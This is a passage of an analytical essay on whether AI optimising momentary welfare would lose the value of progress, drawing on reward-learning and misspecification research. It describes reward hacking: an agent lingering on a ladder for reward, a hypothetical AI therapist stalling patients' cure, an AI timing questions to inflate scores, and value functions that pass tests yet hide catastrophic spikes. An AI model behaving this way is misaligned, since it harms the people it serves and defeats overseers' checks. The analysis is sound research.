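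The findings of Alaybek and colleagues concern memories of particular experiences, such as a day at work, and may not apply to considered judgements about whole lives. They still weaken the case for treating an ordinary satisfaction rating as evidence that people value a rise. If someone gives a high rating to a holiday that got better every day, the rating may reflect how good the last day was rather than the improvement.

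Memory doesn't always favour good endings. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, ran nine studies in which 569 people in total opened boxes of objects at an imaginary garage sale. Every box had the same total value, but the valuable objects were either spread evenly or grouped at the beginning, middle or end. Soon afterwards, people strongly preferred the boxes that began with valuable objects and overestimated the value of those boxes. They were also worse at remembering the values of individual objects in them, perhaps because they had linked the value to the box as a whole.

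After a night's delay, people liked boxes containing a group of valuable objects equally well no matter when the group appeared. But those who had already rated the boxes shortly after opening them still preferred early rewards. Neither result shows a preference for improvement. The experiment suggests that an AI could learn different preferences from the same people and the same experiences, depending on when it first asked them. It doesn't show that people are indifferent to the direction of their lives, because it involved small rewards and no personal progress.

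### Learning from comparisons

An AI can learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of histories, often short clips of behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a common method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. It assumes that each state has a reward, and that the probability of someone choosing history A over history B is

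1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

where R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the rewards in each history. The AI looks for the rewards that best predict people's choices.

A sum of rewards doesn't depend on their order, so the method predicts that people will split evenly between an uphill and a downhill life that contain the same states. If 90 per cent choose the uphill life, no set of rewards can fit this result, and the AI can only treat the preference as noise.

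In practice, the states in the two histories would rarely be identical. If the states included people's ages, the AI could fit the choices by giving more reward to happiness in old age than in childhood. With Loewenstein and Prelec's weights of 0.55 for the first period and 1.45 for the last, moving one point of welfare from childhood to old age would add 0.9 to the total. An AI with limited resources would then neglect children to please the old, even though the people who made the choices may only have wanted lives to improve.

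A model that gives one score to a whole history avoids this restriction. Reward models for chatbots often score a complete reply this way, so they can score an argument whose steps build on each other higher than the same sentences in a random order. In principle, such a model could also learn to score the uphill life higher than the downhill one.

Whether a model would learn to value improvement depends on which lives people compare. If it saw only comparisons between uphill and downhill lives, it could fit people's choices just as well by scoring the last period alone. An AI that maximised this score might neglect everyone until the end of their lives. The model also can't learn what people think of a rise that takes forty years if each history it sees covers a single day.

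In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) define agreement with a value, such as benevolence or achievement, by ranking trajectories, or sequences of states and actions. Such a ranking could place a rising life above a falling one made up of the same moments. To make learning manageable, however, they consider only rankings that a sum of rewards for individual steps can represent. This excludes any preference about order that the steps don't reflect.

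Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method learns one reward for each value and a set of weights for each group of people. Separate weights would be useful for the preference for improvement, which nearly a quarter of Loewenstein and Prelec's museum visitors did not share. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them, which may not be true of improvement. Glasgow counts any gain in welfare as an improvement worth having, while Kauppinen looks for success that people have earned, so the two could rank the same lives differently even if they gave improvement the same weight.

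### Striving as a means and as an end

People can prefer a clip of rising welfare without valuing the rise itself. Suppose one clip shows someone's welfare going from 2 to 4 and another shows it going from 4 to 2. Total welfare is the same in both, but a viewer may expect the first person to reach 6 next and the second to fall to 0. The viewer would then choose the first clip because of what they expect to happen afterwards.

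Marklund and colleagues study what happens when an AI mistakes such expectations for rewards. In their introductory example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only for her health, and an assistant can't tell which from her choice alone. In the first case it should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

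Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state, meaning the further reward they expect from there. The common learning method accounts only for the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and enough comparisons link all the states, the AI learns the value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

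They use a world of three states to show that even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. We can think of the states as an athlete's ordinary life, worth 0 per step; training, worth −1; and victory, worth 100. In ordinary life, the athlete has a 1 per cent chance at each step of getting a place to train. Training can lead straight to victory, after which the athlete returns to ordinary life. The best plan is to train and win whenever possible, which yields an average of about 0.97 per step.

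Suppose the AI has learned a reward of 5 for training, because people who saw the athlete training expected a victory. The AI receives 5 per step if the athlete trains forever, but an average of only about 1.03 if the athlete goes on to win, because a long wait follows each victory. The AI therefore keeps the athlete in training forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the share of value in the learned reward, the AI makes this mistake if victory is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

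Real achievements often have the features that cause the problem: victory is hard to repeat, and preparing for it is unpleasant and easy to continue. The theorem covers only the simple example, but Marklund and colleagues point to similar behaviour in video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it kept earning reward for being close to success and finishing the level would have ended the game.

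They also imagine an AI therapist that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually increase the time. An AI that learned from records of such sessions might receive a reward each time a patient resisted for a minute. Because a cured patient would stop coming, the AI could get more reward by repeating the first exercise for ever than by helping the patient progress to a cure.

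Human feedback can also reflect how well someone acts. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Bradley Knox and colleagues on systems that learn an action's "advantage", or how good it is compared with the best available action. Suppose a judge compares two clips. In the first, someone in a bad situation does everything possible and their welfare rises from 2 to 4. In the second, someone in a good situation makes a careless choice and their welfare falls from 8 to 7. The judge might prefer the first clip because the person in it acted better, even though welfare is much higher in the second and the judge may place no value on a rise.

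Using the exact advantage as a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. The best action always scores 0 and any other action scores less, so the AI gains nothing by prolonging the struggle. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned advantage was approximate. This could happen if an error gives some harmless action a score of 0.1 instead of 0, because an AI that can repeat the action will earn more by doing so forever than by finishing its task.

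These results don't show that striving is only a means. Yudkowsky wanted people to value the race as well as the victory, and on that view the true reward for training might be positive. But people who value striving as an end will often make the same choices as people who value it as a means, because striving usually comes before success. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask about cases where the two groups would choose differently, such as a choice between an earned victory and an equally enjoyable one received as a gift, or between effort that everyone knows will fail and a pleasant rest. They would also have to show complete lives, so that people's choices didn't depend on what they expected to happen next.

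### Knowing that people value progress and pursuing it

A language model could learn from philosophy and psychology texts that people often prefer lives that get better over time, and could use this knowledge to predict their choices. But the knowledge would not give it a reason to improve anyone's life.

The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separates measuring how well a history satisfies a value from deciding how much weight to give that value. An AI could accurately measure how well each history satisfies the value of progress, but give that value almost no weight when it chooses what to do. It would then answer questions about progress correctly while acting to bring about a future in which welfare stays level. Giving it better information about human preferences would improve the measure without changing the weight.

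Asking a chatbot which of Velleman's lives is better therefore tests mainly what it knows. Researchers could better test what it pursues by giving it a decision in which choosing improvement meant giving up some total welfare. They could ask an AI agent to plan someone's next five years, with Temkin's rising life and the declining one with slightly more welfare among the possible results. They could describe the options as ordinary schedules, so that the agent was less likely to recognise a philosophical puzzle. Its choice would still show only what it did in that situation, and it might choose differently if it had more power over people's lives.

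Designers could make an AI's understanding of progress affect its plans by giving it the goal of producing whatever people would judge best. But people's judgements depend on what they are asked and when. The Harvard students wanted the French dinner sooner when they considered it alone and later when they considered it with another dinner, and the people who opened boxes preferred early rewards only if someone asked them soon enough. If the AI could decide when and how to ask, it could get more favourable answers, and so a higher score, without making anyone's life better.

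## How much of the future's value would be lost

Suppose an AI brings everyone to the highest possible level of welfare and keeps them there, so that nothing ever improves again. If trajectory value exists, this future lacks it, but the loss could be anywhere from small to nearly total. Yudkowsky's prediction of "almost nothing of worth" doesn't establish how large the loss would be, because his best-known example, boredom, concerns variety rather than improvement. The size of the loss depends on how progress and the level of welfare combine to determine a future's value.

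### Three ways of combining welfare and progress

Let W be the average level of welfare and P the amount of progress, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A future with full welfare and full progress scores 100 under all three rules below.

| Rule | Formula | Flat future (W = 1, P = 0) | Middling future (W = 0.5, P = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus: progress adds up to a tenth | 90W + 10P | 90 | 50 |
| Half-value: progress scales half the value | 50W + 50WP | 50 | 37.5 |
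| Product: progress multiplies the whole | 100WP | 0 | 25 |

Velleman's judgement that the uphill life is better than the downhill one fits all three rules, because each gives a higher score to more progress at the same average welfare. Someone can therefore share that judgement and still think a flat future loses very little.

If welfare can be negative, the product rule has the strange consequence that improvement makes a miserable future worse. A future with W at −0.5 scores −50 if things steadily get better and 0 if they never do. A defender would have to limit the rule to futures that are good on average.

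The flat future's losses of 10, 50 and 100 points assume that full welfare and full progress are possible together. That may be true if progress means growing knowledge, but not if it means rising welfare, because welfare can only rise if it starts below its maximum. If welfare climbs steadily from 1 − P to 1 over the whole future, for example, its average is 1 − P/2.

| Future | W | P | Bonus | Half-value | Product |
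|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Gentle rise | 0.75 | 0.5 | 72.5 | 56.25 | 37.5 |
| Steep rise | 0.5 | 1 | 55 | 50 | 50 |

Under the bonus rule, the flat future is now the best one, because the bonus is too small to make up for the welfare lost in any rise. Under the half-value rule, the gentle rise is best, and the flat future is worth about 11 per cent less. The flat future is still worthless only under the product rule.

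An AI that started from today's world would have to raise welfare to its maximum before holding it there, and that rise would be a kind of progress. If P is the share of the future during which life is improving, a century of improvement in a billion years gives a P of one ten-millionth, which hardly changes the flat future's scores. If P instead measures how much life improves from beginning to end, the same century could bring P to its maximum, and the flat billion years after it would lose nothing. The loss is therefore large only if the future's value depends on progress continuing, not just on progress having happened.

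Suppose the value of a civilisation is its total welfare multiplied by the share of its time that it spends improving. Anyone who accepts this product rule must also accept that long periods of unchanging happiness add little value. A century in which annual welfare rises steadily from 0 to 1 is worth 50. Adding a billion years at full welfare raises the value to only about 100, so the billion years add no more than the first century did.

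### What happens to a good that the objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI whose objective covers only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. They assume that people want more of each attribute and that resources are limited, and prove that if the AI's optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level.

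If an attribute missing from the AI's objective is still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective does cover, and get a higher score. The AI therefore hasn't finished optimising until every missing attribute is at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100, so the best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, and no level can fall below 0, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. When they plotted true value during this kind of optimisation, it rose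 at first, then levelled off and fell below its starting point. This happened whichever two attributes the objective included.

Trajectory value fits this model badly. The proof requires every attribute to use up resources, so that reducing one always frees resources for others. If welfare is capped at 10, a rise through 4, 6, 8 and 10 totals 28, while a flat future at the cap totals 40, so giving up the rise gains 12. But a decline through 10, 8, 6 and 4 also totals 28, so going from flat to falling would lose that 12 again. An AI that maximises momentary welfare therefore has no general reason to produce decline, and it leaves the slope near zero, well above the minimum.

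The AI would choose a decline if that produced more total welfare, as it does by a slight margin in Temkin's example. Discounting can also lead the AI to choose a decline. In the earlier fuel example, a discount factor of 0.9 would make it burn more fuel early, so welfare would fall from about 2.3 to 1.7 instead of staying at 2.

Variety and achievement fit the model better. As in the argument about boredom, the AI settles on a single kind of experience if one scores even slightly above the rest. If effort makes people's moments less pleasant, the AI will remove the effort, and with it any success people have earned. The theorem therefore supports Yudkowsky's worry about boredom more than it supports the worry about direction.

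Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. An AI could keep the attributes missing from its objective at their starting levels while it improves the others, or people could revise the objective at regular intervals. If the missing attribute is the rate of improvement, the first remedy would stop working as welfare approached its ceiling. Regular revision is more promising, because people might notice that nothing had improved for a century and change the objective. This would work only if the AI left them able to change it and they still cared about the lack of improvement.

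### How bad the minimum is

Losing all of one good may do limited damage. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates this with a world containing only happiness, x, and beauty, y. True value is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises happiness alone reaches about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This leaves people worse off if they started with 3 of each, but slightly better off if they started with 2 of each.

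Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a second theorem, that the harm can be unlimited. However low a level of value we pick, true value eventually falls below it if some missing attribute can sink far enough. Neth objects that the attribute may not be able to sink that far, as with beauty in the example above. The theorem also relies on a condition called compactness, which roughly requires that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than whatever level of value we pick. Neth points out that no measure of value with a lower limit can satisfy this condition. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the three rules, since none can go below 0 when W and P lie between 0 and 1.

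Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under "Minimal Balance", every best possible state contains more than the minimum of at least one missing feature. An AI that ignores those features then falls short of the best, though it may still improve on the present. The stronger condition, "Actual Balance", requires that the present contains more than the minimum of some missing feature, and that any state with only the minimum of that feature is worse than the present. If this condition holds, the AI eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

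To apply this to whole futures, suppose that without the AI people would get the middling future in the first table, and that no progress counts as the minimum. The AI's flat future is then better by 40 points under the bonus rule and by 12.5 under the half-value rule, but worse by 25 under the product rule. Actual Balance therefore holds only under the product rule. People who accept either of the other two rules could regret the missing progress and still be glad that they built the AI.

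### Objectives that pass a test and still fail

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether testing an AI's values before releasing it could rule out disaster. In their model, a human value function and the AI's value function each give every state of the world a score from 0 to 1. Researchers release the AI if the two functions are similar enough. As its power grows, the AI makes the states it values more likely. Cross and colleagues call the AI's values catastrophic if expected human value approaches the lowest possible level as the AI's power grows without limit, however the AI optimises.

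In one version of the test, the AI's value function may differ from the human one by more than a set tolerance only on a small share of the states that the researchers sample. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic value function passes this test, however strict it is. They build one by making small adjustments to the human function and adding a very narrow spike at the state that humans consider worst, so that the AI scores that state highest. The researchers will hardly ever sample the spike, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will reach it.

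A momentary objective goes wrong in a different way. It matches people's judgments of welfare everywhere but always leaves out the order of events, with no hidden spike. Both value functions in this model score states of the world, so if a state describes a single time, even the human function leaves out the value of change.

The mathematics also allows a "state" to be a whole history, so the human function can include progress. But researchers would then have far more to check, because a world with four states has over a million possible histories of ten periods. Cross and colleagues prove that disagreement about a single state is enough to allow catastrophe in a version of the model with finitely many states, none of them perfect by human standards. Treating histories as states would therefore lower the tolerable error rate from just under one in four to less than one in a million.

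Under the product rule, a sum of momentary welfare is itself catastrophic if every history with the highest total is flat, because those histories all score 0. If some histories with the same total contain progress, such as progress in knowledge, the sum doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic, because an AI might happen to choose one of them.

Cross and colleagues also consider an AI that cares about every attribute humans care about but trades them off differently. In one of their examples, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It might buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They prove that such an AI can bring human value down to a given level exactly when some efficient outcome is that bad by human standards. An efficient outcome is one where improving any attribute means reducing another.

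The three futures in the second table are all efficient in this sense. If an AI followed the bonus rule and people's values followed the product rule, the AI would choose the flat future, which is worth nothing to them, even though its objective gave some weight to progress. (The product rule doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumptions, because extra welfare adds nothing when P is 0, but the table shows the result directly.) The opposite error can also lose value. If people's values followed the bonus rule and the AI followed the product rule, it would choose the steep rise, which is worth 55 to them, instead of the flat future, which is worth 90. An AI that left progress out of its objective would have chosen the flat future.

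Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic value functions exist, and do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. They describe their spiked function as not particularly natural, and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humanity. Estimating the chance of disaster would require assumptions about which value functions training favours. It seems reasonable to assume that training favours simple ones, but the estimate would then depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

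An informal account of the work, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic*, adds that one kind of test does exclude the worst cases. If the AI's scores are close to human scores for every state, the outcome it scores highest can't be far below the human best. Under the bonus rule, a momentary objective passes such a test, because leaving out progress changes the score of any history by at most 10 points. The loss therefore can't exceed 10 points, however powerful the AI is. According to the account, researchers probably couldn't guarantee such closeness in general, because a tiny local change in either scoring function can break it.

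### Value as a product of many factors

The most developed defence of the product rule is in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series. They suggest that the value of the future may be the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, in which case one serious flaw would remove most of the value even if everything else went well. For example, six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03.

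This calculation describes futures that nobody is steering. A powerful optimiser would push the factors in its objective close to 1, and the product would then depend on the ones it ignored. The model also doesn't specify whether progress is one of the factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill come close to including it when they describe a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but lack meaningful autonomy or growth. They say such a future might lose almost everything of value on a theory of welfare that counts goods besides experience. But these machines lack several things, so the example doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the lack of growth.

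Their way of measuring value provides a test of the three rules. They assign 0 to human extinction without any worthwhile successor and 1 to the best future humanity could realistically achieve. Any other future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even chance of either. If the best future scores 100 on the three rules and extinction scores 0, the half-value rule implies that a flat future at full welfare is only as good as that even chance. The product rule implies that it is no better than extinction. Someone who accepted this would have to think that a one-in-a-million chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, was better than guaranteed permanent happiness for everyone.

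That is very hard to believe if all the happy future lacks is a rising level of welfare, but easier if it also lacks learning, achievement and contact with reality, since some people think happiness without these is worth little. The product rule therefore looks more plausible for a broad package of goods than for trajectory value alone.

Someone unsure about the rules can still estimate the loss. With 80 per cent confidence in the bonus rule, 15 per cent in the half-value rule and 5 per cent in the product rule, the expected loss from a flat future is 20.5 points out of 100. More than half of that comes from the two less likely rules. (The estimate assumes that full welfare and full progress are possible together, and that a point means the same under each rule.)

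Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss views on which value grows in proportion to the resources used. On these views, each large enough parcel of space and time adds to the total independently, so the best future repeats one ideal parcel as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that this parcel might be a planet lasting for an entire epoch. Such a planet could have a long history of improvement, which every copy would include. These views therefore don't necessarily favour Bostrom's endless minute of ecstasy, because adding up parcels loses trajectory value only if the parcels are too short to contain any.

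### Whether small errors in values are always disastrous

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says that readers of Yudkowsky often conclude that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to produce worthless or horrible outcomes. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is that two measures of value can agree closely about the options people normally face, but the agreement may break down across the far larger range of options that a powerful optimiser searches. If it breaks down completely, a top score on the wrong measure is no evidence of true value, and we should expect the result to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

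Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. Part of that account is clear for momentary welfare and progress. Better medicine today both raises the level of welfare and makes life better than it was, but once welfare reaches its ceiling, it stays high and the improvement stops. The level is still part of what people value, and the AI has maximised it, so the outcome is far from random. Under the bonus rule, it keeps at least nine-tenths of the value.

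Carlsmith also observes that some people, including several of his friends, hold values that approve of repeating the best experiences for ever. A looping future may lose nothing by their standards, though it loses almost everything by Yudkowsky's. If the two sides would still disagree after careful reflection, each would regard the other's preferred future as ruined. Reflection might lead them to agree, but Carlsmith regards this as a strong and convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.
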